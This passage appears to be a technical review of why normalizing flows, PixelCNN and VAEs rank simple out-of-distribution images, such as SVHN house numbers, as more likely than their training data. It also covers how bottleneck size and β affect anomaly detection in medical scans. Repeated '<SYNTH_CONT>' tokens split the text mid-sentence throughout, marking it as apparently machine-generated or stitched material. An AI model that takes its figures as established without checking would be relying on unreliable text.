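Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-density of the model trained on CIFAR-10 into its base term and its volume term. The base term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was clearly higher, by enough to outweigh that difference.

"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" tested whether the volume term was the cause by using a version of Glow in which that term is constant. Its coupling layers shift their inputs but never rescale them, and the only other layers that affect volume multiply the channels at each position by a fixed matrix. The log-determinant is therefore the same for every image, and the ranking of images depends only on the base term. SVHN images still received higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10 images, so the problem had moved to the base term.

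Chance errors in training do not seem to explain the higher likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues trained five Glow models from different starting weights and averaged their likelihoods, and the histograms hardly changed. If each model had its own accidental peaks in unfamiliar regions, averaging would have flattened them. The unfamiliar images also had higher likelihoods throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped.

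### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked for an explanation in the data. Suppose that two image sources share the same average image x₀, and that the model's log-density curves downward in every direction around it, like a hilltop. The source whose images vary less then stays nearer the top and gets the higher average log-density. If q is the unfamiliar source and p* the familiar one, a second-order approximation gives

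E_q[log p(x)] − E_p*[log p(x)] ≈ ½ Tr{∇²log p(x₀) (Σ_q − Σ_p*)}.

Here Σ stands for the covariance of each source and ∇² for the table of second derivatives, which describes the curvature. For the constant-volume Glow, they reduced this to a sum over the three colour channels, with these pixel variances (added up over the 1,024 positions, on a scale from 0 to 1):

| Colour channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
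|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

In the first channel, this means that a pixel typically varies by about 63 grey levels in CIFAR-10 and by about 56 in SVHN. The predicted advantage of SVHN is

(1/2σ²) [12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²],

where σ² is the variance of the base distribution and the α values depend on the channel-mixing matrices. Squares are never negative, so the formula predicts an advantage for SVHN whatever values training finds. Nalisnick and colleagues summarize this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10.

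The argument also fits other observations. ImageNet has the largest variance of the datasets compared, and a Glow trained on it gave higher densities to CIFAR-10 than to ImageNet and much higher densities to SVHN. Moving an image's pixel values towards mid-grey reduces their variance, and doing so raised the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images.

The derivation is loose, though. The first-order term vanishes only if the two average images coincide, and at some pixels they differ by as much as 38 grey levels. The calculation also leaves out the networks that compute the shifts. A coupling layer adds a shift to one half of the input, computed from the other half, so the curvature depends on how the shift varies. The claim that the sign holds for any parameter values relies on ignoring this. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image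 Complexity*, also object that the analysis implicitly treats the base and volume terms as consistent across datasets when they differ considerably.

A more basic gap is that the variance at each pixel doesn't measure how neighbouring pixels relate to one another. Shuffling the pixels of a photograph would hardly affect such figures, but it would turn the image into something close to noise.

### A VAE beside a flow

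Nalisnick and colleagues found the same reversal with a VAE and with PixelCNN, a model that predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. They did not give bits per dimension for these two models, but in 2020 Xiao and colleagues did for their own versions of Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE. Of these three, only the VAE has a bottleneck, with 100 latent variables.

| Trained on | Test images | VAE | Glow | PixelCNN |
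|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 4.12 | 4.05 | 3.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 3.63 | 2.65 | 2.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | Constant colour | 2.49 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 5.98 | 9.38 | 10.17 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3.20 | 3.25 | 2.68 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 2.18 | 2.10 | 1.51 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Constant colour | 4.21 | 1.35 | 4.01 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Noise | 8.89 | 8.96 | 7.71 |

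For the models trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN scores better than CIFAR-10 by 0.49 bits per dimension with the VAE and by 1.40 with Glow. Noise scores worse than CIFAR-10 by 1.86 with the VAE and by 5.33 with Glow. The two models fit CIFAR-10 about equally well, but the VAE's scores for SVHN and noise differ much less from its CIFAR-10 score.

Such a narrow range does not harm a detector by itself, because halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged. The AUROC depends on the gap between the two groups of images relative to the spread within each group. If the bits per dimension of both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.5, a gap of 0.49 in the wrong direction gives an AUROC of 0.24, and a gap of 1.40 gives 0.02. The measured values follow the same pattern. Xiao and colleagues' VAE had an AUROC of 0.19 on SVHN, while other researchers' Glow models had less than 0.1.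 The VAE's narrow range makes its ranking of the images less wrong on this pair of datasets.

The narrow range becomes a problem when a detector corrects the score for image complexity. Suppose it subtracts 3 bits per dimension more for noise than for photographs. With the Glow figures, noise would still score 2.33 bits per dimension worse than photographs. With the VAE figures, it would score 1.14 better, and the detector would not flag it.

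Xiao and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck "probably" causes the narrow range, but they did not isolate its effect. All their VAEs had 100 latent variables, so they did not test the effect of changing the latent size. The VAE also differs from Glow in more than its bottleneck. For instance, its decoder treats all colour values as independent once the latent vector is fixed, so unlike the other two models, it cannot use one pixel to predict the next. When they varied the width of the VAE's layers from a quarter to four times the original, the AUROC on SVHN stayed between 0.18 and 0.20, which suggests that network size matters little.

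Their own figures for Fashion-MNIST also count against a simple version of the explanation, because the VAE and Glow agree closely. MNIST scores better than Fashion-MNIST by 1.02 with the VAE and 1.15 with Glow, and noise scores worse by 5.69 and 5.71. The bottleneck may be less severe on these images, since 100 latent variables represent 1,024 input values instead of 3,072, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the latent space.

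The noise figures also need caution. Xiao and colleagues describe their noise as uniform random draws from the 256 values for each pixel. If all the draws are independent, no probability model can average fewer than 8 bits per value. But the reported figures are 5.98 for the VAE trained on CIFAR-10 and 7.71 for the PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST. The noise was therefore probably less random than the description suggests (resizing an image or repeating one colour channel would have that effect), or the figures contain an error. If every model scored the same images, the comparison between models still stands, but 1.86 is a poor guide to how a VAE treats pure noise.

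### Predicting pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues examined the layers of flows to find out why they favour certain images. RealNVP's early coupling layers typically split the image's pixels in a checkerboard pattern and transform the black pixels, using a network whose only input is the white ones. The best shift subtracts the network's prediction of each black pixel, leaving only the prediction error. The layer can then multiply this error by a scale factor. A large factor raises the volume term but lowers the base term, so the factor can be large only where the prediction is accurate.

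Suppose the prediction is typically off by 16 grey levels in a patch of grass and by 2 on a plain wall. The layer can then magnify the errors on the wall eight times more than those in the grass, to give latent values of the same size. Each hidden value on the wall then adds log₂ 8 = 3 more bits to the log-density than each one in the grass. This would explain why the volume term favours house numbers, which have large areas of even colour. It also fits the constant-volume control, where the scale cannot change, so small prediction errors leave the latent values closer to the origin and raise the base term instead.

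None of this requires the network to recognize an object. A RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well, and the outline of the digit was visible in the latent values, especially after Kirichenko and colleagues averaged them over 40 draws of the dequantisation noise. A flow does learn something about its training set, but this has little influence on the density. Kirichenko and colleagues used a RealNVP trained on CelebA to encode images from SVHN and CIFAR-10, then randomly redrew the latent values for a 10 × 10 square in the middle. When they ran the flow backwards, it put a face in the square.

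The layers can also pass information to each other. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the checkerboard with masks that cover the top or bottom half of the image, so that a hidden pixel has few visible neighbours. The first layer predicted the bottom half badly. The second layer reproduced the top half of a handwritten digit almost perfectly, although the network had been trained only on clothes and the top could not have been inferred from the bottom of the digit. The first layer had encoded information about the top half into the bottom half, and the second layer used it. They call this coupling layer co-adaptation.

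*Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks* (Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) measured how much of the density comes from local detail. The study took the difference between each pixel and the mean of the 3 × 3 block around it, and used a histogram of these differences to give each image a crude score. Across SVHN and CIFAR-10 images, the rank correlation between this score and the log-likelihoods from Glow was above 0.83. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the images in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.) For small Glow models that process only 8 × 8 patches, the correlation was above 0.95. Full Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (photographs similar to CIFAR-10's but sorted into more classes) and a broad collection called 80 Million Tiny Images all ranked images in almost the same order, with correlations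 above 0.96.

They also used a Fourier transform to split images into amplitudes, which record how strong each pattern of coarse or fine detail is, and phases, which record where the patterns lie. They then combined the amplitudes of one photograph with the phases of another. The resulting image looks like the second photograph, but its Glow likelihood had a correlation above 0.8 with the likelihood of images with the same amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of images with the same phases.

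### Flows with less access to local detail

If local prediction is the cause, weakening it should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this in two ways and reported the results as histograms, without AUROC scores.

First they changed the masks in a RealNVP with eight coupling layers, without changing the model's size. With the checkerboard mask, MNIST digits received higher densities than the clothing images used in training, and SVHN house numbers received higher densities than the training faces. Masks that cover half the image improved the ranking, but the digits and house numbers still had higher densities on average. The third mask, the cycle-mask, forces information about one quarter of the image to pass through several layers before it can affect that quarter again, which hinders co-adaptation. With this mask, clothing had a higher average density than digits, but faces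 remained slightly below house numbers.

The other change was to insert a narrow layer into the network that computes the scales and shifts, so that the network can no longer reproduce its input. Unlike a VAE's bottleneck, this one leaves the latent space at full size, and the flow remains invertible with an exact density. On Fashion-MNIST, with widths of 100, 50 and 10, narrower layers lowered the densities of MNIST digits, while the densities of clothing stayed the same and were higher than those of the digits at all three widths. On CelebA, with widths of 150, 80 and 30, the ranking improved, but SVHN images still received slightly higher densities than faces.

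Schirrmeister and colleagues made a more drastic change by replacing Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods, with fully connected layers. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, although the new model's likelihood was much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension instead of 2.9.

They also found a way to use an ordinary Glow by scoring images with only part of its log-density. Their Glow works at three scales. After the first, half of the latent values go straight to the output, and after the second, half of the remainder do. Only a quarter of the values, 768 for a CIFAR-10 image, reach the last scale, where the image has shrunk to a 4 × 4 grid. Each scale contributes one term to the log-density. The early scales contribute most of it, and their combined contributions correlate almost perfectly between models trained on different datasets. For the last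 scale, the average correlation between such models is 0.26, compared with 0.99 for the full likelihood. When they combined the last-scale values of one image with the earlier values of another and ran the flow backwards, the last-scale values determined what kind of object appeared.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP on image features instead of pixels. They passed each image through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and used the 1,792 features it computes. The table compares these results with those of ordinary flows. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and buildings.

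| Change | Trained on | Tested against | Ordinary flow (AUROC) | Changed method (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected Glow | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Last scale of Glow only | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.09 | 0.93 |
| Last scale of Glow only | CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Last scale of Glow only | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Flow on EfficientNet features | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.73 |
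| Flow on EfficientNet features | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Flow on EfficientNet features | CelebA | SVHN | 0.06 | 1.00 |

The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on images. The improvement comes from EfficientNet, which learned from labelled photographs which differences between images matter, so the flow would also miss any anomaly that those features don't capture. In a 2025 version of this approach, Järve and colleagues fitted diffusion models to image features. The diffusion models mostly detected unfamiliar images better than simpler density estimators did, but a single bell curve did better on a 200-class version of ImageNet.

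Flows can also separate two datasets if they are trained on examples of both. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a RealNVP to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of SVHN, and it separated them cleanly. But it gave CelebA about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. A model trained to lower the likelihood of CelebA gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

### What a pair of datasets can show

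One pair of datasets on which a well-trained model rates the unfamiliar images as more likely shows that such models don't always give unfamiliar images low densities. It is much weaker evidence about how often detectors fail in use. Researchers keep testing CIFAR-10 against SVHN because detectors are known to fail on that pair, and Kim and Yoon say they picked the pairs for their noise experiment for the same reason. Whether a detector would fail on images from a factory camera depends on whether the anomalies look plainer than the normal images. A scratch adds detail and a missing label removes it, so the model might give a scratched item a lower density than normal items and an unlabeled one a higher density.

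The house numbers in SVHN differ from photographs of animals in content, smoothness, contrast and colour, so a good AUROC doesn't show which difference the score depends on. CIFAR-100, which has different objects from CIFAR-10 but similar photographs, is the hardest case in the table. The last-scale score reaches 0.93 on SVHN but 0.60 on CIFAR-100. Preparing the images can add more differences. To test a colour model on MNIST, Xiao and colleagues repeated the single grey channel three times, which gives images far simpler than any photograph. Their VAE's AUROC on these images was 0.008.

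Comparisons between models trained in separate runs have a similar weakness. SVHN's advantage was 1.08 bits per dimension with Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow and 1.40 with Xiao and colleagues' Glow. That difference of 0.32 is about a third of the difference in SVHN's advantage between Xiao and colleagues' Glow and their VAE.

Osada and colleagues tested the effect of image complexity by making two series of increasingly complex images, measuring complexity by the length of the compressed file. One series was random noise averaged over blocks of 1 to 32 pixels, and the other was CIFAR-10 photographs, either coarsened or overlaid with noise. They ran both series through five flows trained on CIFAR-10, including Glow, its constant-volume version and Residual Flow. In all ten combinations, simpler images had latent vectors closer to the origin. The volume term was also higher for simpler images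 in the six combinations where it can vary. They object to explanations based only on the design of flows, because PixelCNN is not a flow and fails in the same way.

*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) uses a single dataset, ranking the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the density that various models gave them. The models were Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model, iGPT (a transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel) and two networks that compute image features. The smoothest images ranked highest and the busiest lowest for every model except DINOv2, one of the feature networks. The rank correlation between an image's position in this order and the length of its compressed file was 0.90 for PixelCNN++ and 0.73 for iGPT.

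Some of the models ranked images in a similar order even when retrained on very little data. A Glow trained on only the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest density, which are the busiest, ranked the test images in the same order as the original model (a correlation of 1.00). Another was trained on only the single lowest-density image, and its rankings at two points in training had correlations of 0.89 and 0.84 with the original. For iGPT, the figures were 0.96 and 0.94. The tendency to rate simple images as more likely therefore does not depend on training on many of them, and seems to come largely from the networks and how they learn. Entropy and intrinsic dimension describe which images get higher density, but the training distribution alone does not easily explain these results.

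### Transformer flows and recent VAEs

Nearly all of this evidence on flows comes from Glow, RealNVP and their relatives. According to Shirvani, interest in flows declined around 2021 and 2022 and revived in 2025 with TarFlow, a transformer flow. Most of these experiments were over by then. Kim and Yoon still used Glow in 2026, and Lu and colleagues' list of models includes neither a transformer flow nor a VAE. In October 2026, *Normalizing Flow Maps* listed the successes of transformer flows as image generation, video generation and sampling the states of physical systems. Chen and colleagues judge their transformer flow by the images it generates. No published test of a transformer flow on dataset pairs such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN seems to exist.

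Transformer flows are probably affected too. TarFlow also relies on prediction, and smooth patches are easier to predict than busy ones. iGPT, another transformer, ranks simple images as the most likely. However, the Gaussian noise that Zhai and colleagues added in training, with a standard deviation of about 6 grey levels, might weaken the effect. If the test images receive the same noise, no image, even a plain one, can average fewer than about 4.7 bits per dimension. The constant grey image that scored 0.59 with Glow would lose most of its advantage, though it could still rank ahead of the photographs.

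The evidence on VAEs is even more limited. The figures above come from small models with a single layer of latent variables. Xiao and colleagues cite one older VAE with a very deep hierarchy that slightly reduced the problem but gave much worse likelihood estimates.

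## What changes when the VAE's latent space is made smaller or larger

Xiao and colleagues suspected that the bottleneck narrows a VAE's range of scores, but they gave every VAE 100 latent variables. Others have varied the bottleneck, mostly in medical imaging, where their detectors usually look for a lesion within a scan. The experiments on CIFAR-10 and SVHN instead compare whole collections of images, and the bottleneck affects the two tasks differently.

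### The number of latent variables and the weight β

There are two ways to tighten a bottleneck. One is to reduce the number of latent variables, d, which limits the dimension of the surface of decoder means. The other is to multiply the KL term in the training objective by a weight β:

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

Researchers call this model a β-VAE. With β = 1 it is an ordinary VAE, and with β = 0 it behaves much like a plain autoencoder, which has no prior on its codes. When β is above 1, moving the encoder's distribution away from the prior lowers the training loss only if it improves the reconstruction by β times as much as it would need to at β = 1.

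If the decoder's noise is normal with a fixed variance σ², dividing the objective by β gives the objective of an ordinary VAE with noise variance βσ², apart from a constant. Raising β tenfold therefore has the same effect on the trained encoder and decoder as assuming ten times as much noise variance in the data. In a linear model, a latent variable improves the objective only if the data's variance along its direction exceeds βσ².

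In the linear example from earlier, the data vary along a horizontal line with variance 9.25, and the noise variance is 0.25. Point A lies off the line, and point B lies on it but far from the centre. The table gives their squared reconstruction errors with the decoder trained for each β.

| β | Average normal input | A = (0, 2) | B = (15, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 4 | 16.4 |
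| 37 | 9.5 | 4 | 225 |

With β = 1, the error exposes A but not B, as before. With β = 10, the model pulls every reconstruction about a quarter of the way towards the centre. The error then exposes B, but A stands out less because normal inputs also have larger errors. At β = 37, βσ² reaches 9.25 and the model returns the centre for every input, so A has a smaller error than the average normal input. With β = 0, a model with two latent variables could copy every input exactly, so all the errors would be zero.

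### Posterior collapse

The model at β = 37 shows posterior collapse, which Muñoz, Hess and colleagues (2026) describe in *Variational autoencoders for anomaly detection in choice modelling datasets* as the KL term driving latent dimensions to the prior while the decoder ignores them. The encoder then returns the same distribution for every input, so the latent code carries no information and the KL term is zero.

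Collapse often affects only some latent variables, so a VAE with 256 of them may use far fewer. The unused ones add nothing to the KL term and do not help reconstruction. If all of them collapse, the decoder returns the same output distribution for every input, and a detector based on reconstruction error measures only the distance from one average image.

To prevent collapse, Muñoz and colleagues gradually raise the weight on the KL term from 0 to 1 early in training, so the decoder can learn to use the latent variables before the full penalty applies. In *Mitigating the Reconstruction-Detection Trade-Off in VAE-Based Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Senellart, Solal and colleagues (2026) use "posterior collapse" to mean that the encoder's variance shrinks to zero. This is nearly the opposite condition, because such a code identifies its input very precisely.

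### Why autoencoders restore anomalies

Reconstruction error works as an anomaly score only if a network trained on normal inputs reconstructs abnormal ones badly, and the training objective doesn't require this. Xiao and colleagues found that a VAE trained on clothing reconstructed handwritten digits well, and that one trained on CIFAR-10 reconstructed house numbers well. One reason, according to Muñoz and colleagues, is that a model whose latent space has more dimensions than the intrinsic dimension of the data can reconstruct anomalies as well as normal inputs.

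Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024), in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*, tried to work out how large the code should be. Their first concern is that an autoencoder might learn to copy its input. Let d be the size of the code and D the number of values in the layer just before it. They argue that copying is impossible if d is below D/2, because it would impose D² equations on only 2Dd weights. The rank of the weight matrices gives a stronger result, since linear layers that pass through d numbers cannot preserve D independent values whenever d is below D.

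However, this rules out only a network that copies every possible input. Real images vary in far fewer than D ways, so a network with a narrow bottleneck might still copy any image a hospital produces, including one with a tumour.

Cai and colleagues therefore also describe the ideal code in terms of information. Let X_n be a normal image, X_a an abnormal one and Z the code. Write H for entropy and I(X; Z) for the amount of information that the code carries about the image. An ideal autoencoder satisfies

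I(X_n; Z) = H(X_n) and I(X_a; Z) = H(X_n).

The code should hold everything about the healthy anatomy and nothing about the lesion. Training on normal images encourages the first condition but does not enforce the second. Cai and colleagues propose lowering the entropy of the code until it matches that of the normal images, most simply by reducing the latent dimension d.

The argument has two weaknesses. It assumes that an abnormal image contains all the information in its healthy counterpart, but a tumour can hide or displace the tissue around it. Also, limiting the size of the code does not control which information the encoder keeps, so the encoder might use part of a small code to describe the tumour.

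The idea was tested with plain autoencoders trained on healthy scans of 64 × 64 pixels, using reconstruction error as the anomaly score. RSNA and VinDr-CXR contain chest X-rays, and the other two datasets contain magnetic resonance images (MRI) of the brain. The table gives the AUROC.

| d | RSNA | VinDr-CXR | Brain Tumor | BraTS2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.486 | 0.865 | 0.805 |
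| 32 | 0.628 | 0.525 | 0.871 | 0.821 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.564 | 0.859 | 0.826 |
| 8 | 0.694 | 0.574 | 0.841 | 0.810 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.613 | 0.708 | 0.794 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.605 | 0.473 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.594 | 0.366 | 0.728 |

Each column rises and then falls as the code shrinks. On the X-rays, shrinking the code from 128 numbers to 4 raises the AUROC by about 0.12. On the brain scans, the best size beats 128 by only 0.006 and 0.021, and very small codes do much worse. Cai and colleagues say the brain scans need a larger code because MRI slices vary more between healthy people and between positions in the head.

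Using a single latent variable reverses the ranking on Brain Tumor. One number can hardly describe an individual slice, so the error probably reflects mainly how much the slice differs from a typical one. Healthy slices in this dataset may differ more than those with tumours.

Cai and colleagues chose the best latent size d from results on the test images, which they acknowledge is undesirable. A hospital without examples of the anomalies could not choose d this way. Their comparison with a VAE also gives the plain autoencoder an advantage, because they tuned d for the autoencoder but left it at 16 for the VAE. On BraTS2021 they also measured how well each model located tumours, using average precision, which averages the share of flagged pixels that are abnormal as the threshold falls. A perfect score is 1, and guessing scores the overall share of abnormal pixels. The untuned VAE reached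 0.44, while the autoencoder with its chosen d reached 0.33.

Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024), in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*, also used plain autoencoders. They trained the models on 256 × 256 slices of healthy brains and pasted a uniform disc into test slices. The latent codes were grids of 2 × 2, 4 × 4, 8 × 8 or 16 × 16 cells with 32 values per cell, so they ranged from 128 to 8,192 numbers.

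The models with the two largest latent codes reproduced the disc along with the brain, so the disc did not show up in the error map. The 4 × 4 model roughly replaced the disc with brain tissue, but it made errors of similar size elsewhere and badly overfitted the training scans. The 2 × 2 model produced something like an average brain, and its error differed most clearly between slices with and without discs.

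This separation of whole slices did not lead to good localization. Using the absolute difference between each pixel and its reconstruction, the 2 × 2 model had an average precision of 0.26 and the 8 × 8 model 0.15. Changing the error measure helped more than changing the size of the code. When Huijben and colleagues compared local contrast instead of pixel values, the 8 × 8 model reached 0.46. Combining both models and two error measures gave 0.66. The second measure was LPIPS, which compares features that a pretrained network computes from the two images. For LPIPS with the 2 × 2 model alone, they report 0.42 in one place and 0.71 in another, and the higher figure would beat their best combination.

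They also found that the epoch with the lowest error on held-out healthy scans was not always best for detection. Training the 2 × 2 model longer made it overfit, yet its reconstructions looked better and no longer showed the disc. The reconstructions also altered the brain's anatomy, so the disc still didn't stand out in the absolute error.

### Twelve VAEs trained on brain scans

Senellart and colleagues varied both the latent dimension d and β in one experiment, using PET scans that show how much glucose each part of the brain takes up. They had 545 scans from 302 healthy people for training and validation, and trained β-VAEs with d of 20, 64 or 256 and β of 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. They ran each of the 12 combinations five times.

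Senellart and colleagues simulated the reduced glucose uptake typical of Alzheimer's disease in healthy test scans, at two levels of severity. They could then compare the model's reconstruction of each altered scan with the original healthy one, which is not possible with real patients because no healthy version of a sick patient's scan is available.

To locate lesions, they took the difference between the input and its reconstruction at every voxel (a 3D pixel), subtracted the average difference at that voxel in healthy scans, and divided by the standard deviation of those healthy differences. Across the 12 models, looser bottlenecks gave better reconstructions of healthy scans but worse detection of simulated lesions.

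The table shows the models with 64 latent variables. Errors are mean squared errors in thousandths, and the ratio is the error on altered scans divided by the error on healthy ones. A ratio of 1 would mean that a lesion does not impair the reconstruction of the healthy brain.

| Model | Error on healthy scans | Error on altered scans, against the healthy original | Ratio | Average precision, milder lesions | Average precision, severe lesions |
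|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1.14 | 1.66 | 1.48 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| β = 10 | 1.18 | 1.67 | 1.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| β = 30 | 1.24 | 1.70 | 1.38 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| β = 50 | 1.26 | 1.72 | 1.37 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| β cycling up to 50 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Sparse VAE | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Raising β from 1 to 50 increases the error on healthy scans by about 11% and raises the average precision from 0.48 to 0.56 on milder lesions, but by only 0.03 on severe ones. The standard deviation of the average precision across five training splits was between 0.02 and 0.05 for these four models, so the differences between neighbouring values of β could be due to chance. Choosing the model with the lowest error on healthy scans would mean choosing β = 1, the worst detector in the table.

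The ratio somewhat overstates the benefit of tightening. As β rose from 1 to 50, the error on altered scans rose slightly, from 1.66 to 1.72, and the ratio fell only because the error on healthy scans rose faster. A higher β therefore did not bring the reconstructions closer to the true healthy brain, although the lesions stood out better in the anomaly maps.

The last two rows show ways to improve detection at a smaller cost in reconstruction. Cycling restarts β at 0 three times during training and raises it each time, so the model alternates between learning to reconstruct and regularizing its latent space. The Sparse VAE instead makes the noise on each latent variable proportional to the variable's own size:

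q(z | x) = N(μ(x), α μ(x)²),

where training sets a separate α for each latent variable. The KL term favours a large α, so a variable that contributes little to reconstruction receives more and more noise and the decoder learns to rely on it less. Senellart and colleagues started with log α = −3, which makes the noise about 22% of the size of the variable. This model had the lowest error on altered scans, at 1.57.

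They also trained the model with β = 10 from 30 random seeds. The ratio varied widely between runs and tended to be worse when the codes of altered scans lay further from those of healthy ones. This distance was always at least ten times the distance between two groups of healthy scans. Over the 30 seeds, the average precision had a standard deviation of 0.033 for this model and 0.020 for the Sparse VAE.

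The best models for reconstruction were thus the ones whose codes separated healthy and altered scans least. A decoder can be expected to return a healthy brain only if its input code resembles a healthy brain's code. By contrast, a detector that scores the code itself needs abnormal inputs to have unusual codes.

Baptiste, Saddem and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE*, trained β-VAEs with eight latent variables on records of normal network traffic and tested them on attacks. As β rose from 0 to 0.5, the AUROC of reconstruction error stayed between 0.962 and 0.968, but detectors that score the code got worse. The AUROC of the average distance from a record's code to the 5,000 nearest training codes fell from 0.977 to 0.917. The AUROC of the distance to the single nearest code fell from 0.941 to 0.751. Their method samples the code from the encoder's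 distribution, and a higher β widens that distribution and pulls it towards the prior, which probably makes the distances less informative.

Senellart and colleagues also tested their models on real scans from 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 healthy people. Without a map of each patient's lesions, they could only score whole scans, by averaging the anomaly map over all voxels. The AUROC was between 0.806 and 0.81 for every model, with no significant differences. With this sample size, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.04, so the test could easily miss a small improvement, but there is no sign that the gains on simulated lesions carry over to diagnosing patients.

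### Why tightening leaves simple images ranked as familiar

Xiao and colleagues varied β in 2020 and scored whole images by their estimated log-likelihood. The table gives the AUROC.

| β | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against SVHN | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested against CelebA | Trained on Fashion-MNIST, tested against MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.189 | 0.499 | 0.191 |
| 0.5 | 0.171 | 0.477 | 0.154 |
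| 5 | 0.194 | 0.528 | 0.231 |
| 10 | 0.153 | 0.462 | 0.225 |

Changing β a hundredfold leaves the ranking of house numbers reversed, with no consistent trend. The result for CelebA faces stays close to 0.5, so the likelihood hardly separates them from CIFAR-10 at any β.

Part of the reason may be their decoder, which assigns probabilities to integer pixel values and can therefore learn a level of uncertainty for each pixel. Raising β amounts to a fixed increase in noise with the normal decoder that Senellart and colleagues used, but not with this one.

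The tasks also differ. The altered PET scan is identical to its healthy original outside the lesion. Each voxel's error is compared with the usual error at the same place, which removes most of the effect of how hard that part of the brain is to reconstruct. A tighter bottleneck makes the lesion harder to encode, so the decoder tends to fill the area with healthy tissue, and the difference appears in the map.

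House-number images and CIFAR-10 photographs differ at nearly every pixel, and the likelihood sums over all pixels. A smaller latent space raises the reconstruction error for both, but busy photographs have more fine detail to lose than plain house numbers. The house numbers may therefore keep their higher likelihood, and the gap may even widen.

A fully collapsed VAE, the extreme case, supports this. With a normal decoder and fixed noise, it returns the average CIFAR-10 image for every input. Its average squared error on CIFAR-10 is therefore the sum of that dataset's pixel variances, which Nalisnick and colleagues' measurements put at about 189. Its average squared error on SVHN's house numbers is the corresponding sum, about 156, plus the squared distance between the two datasets' average images. Unless that squared distance exceeds about 33, the collapsed model still gives house numbers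 a higher average likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

The whole-scan result on real patients also fits this explanation, since averaging over all voxels dilutes any gain from a tighter bottleneck at a lesion. But patients and simulations differ in other ways too. Xiao and colleagues' results also don't show whether a VAE with, for example, four latent variables would rank house numbers differently.

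### Hierarchical VAEs

The decoder of a hierarchical VAE generates the top level of latent variables, z_L, first, then each lower level from the one above it, and finally the image from z₁. The levels usually get smaller towards the top, so the bottleneck is narrowest there.

Havtorn et al. (2021), in *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, argue that the lower levels of a hierarchical VAE learn generic features, such as edges, that describe many kinds of image equally well. They trained one model on Fashion-MNIST and another on MNIST, then gave both the same images. Features in the early layers of the two encoders correlated strongly, while those in later layers correlated less. The model trained on clothing reconstructed handwritten digits well because its lower levels could describe the strokes.

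One experiment replaced the encoder's values for the lower levels of a hierarchical VAE with samples from the distribution that the decoder predicts from the levels above. As more levels were replaced, a model trained on faces first turned a person's sunglasses into ordinary glasses and then removed them. A model trained on clothing reconstructed digits to look more and more like clothes.

This suggests a score that measures how much worse the input fits when the upper levels alone have to explain it. For a chosen number k of lower levels, the algorithm is:

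1. Run the encoder on the input x and compute the ordinary ELBO, using the encoder's values at every level.
2. Keep the encoder's values for the levels above k, and draw levels 1 to k from the decoder's predictions.
3. Decode the result and compute a second bound, ELBO_k(x) = E[log p(x | z) + log p(z_up) − log q(z_up | x)], where z_up stands for the levels above k.
4. Take the difference, score_k(x) = ELBO(x) − ELBO_k(x), and treat high values as signs of an anomaly.

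Each bound equals log p(x) minus a KL divergence from the true posterior. Subtracting them cancels log p(x), the quantity that rates simple images as likely, and leaves

score_k(x) = KL(partly predicted levels ‖ posterior) − KL(encoder ‖ posterior).

The table shows the two bounds in average bits per dimension, followed by their difference. The CIFAR-10 and SVHN figures come from BIVA, a hierarchical VAE with ten levels. The clothing and digit figures come from a simpler three-level model, which Havtorn and colleagues trained on black-and-white versions of the images.

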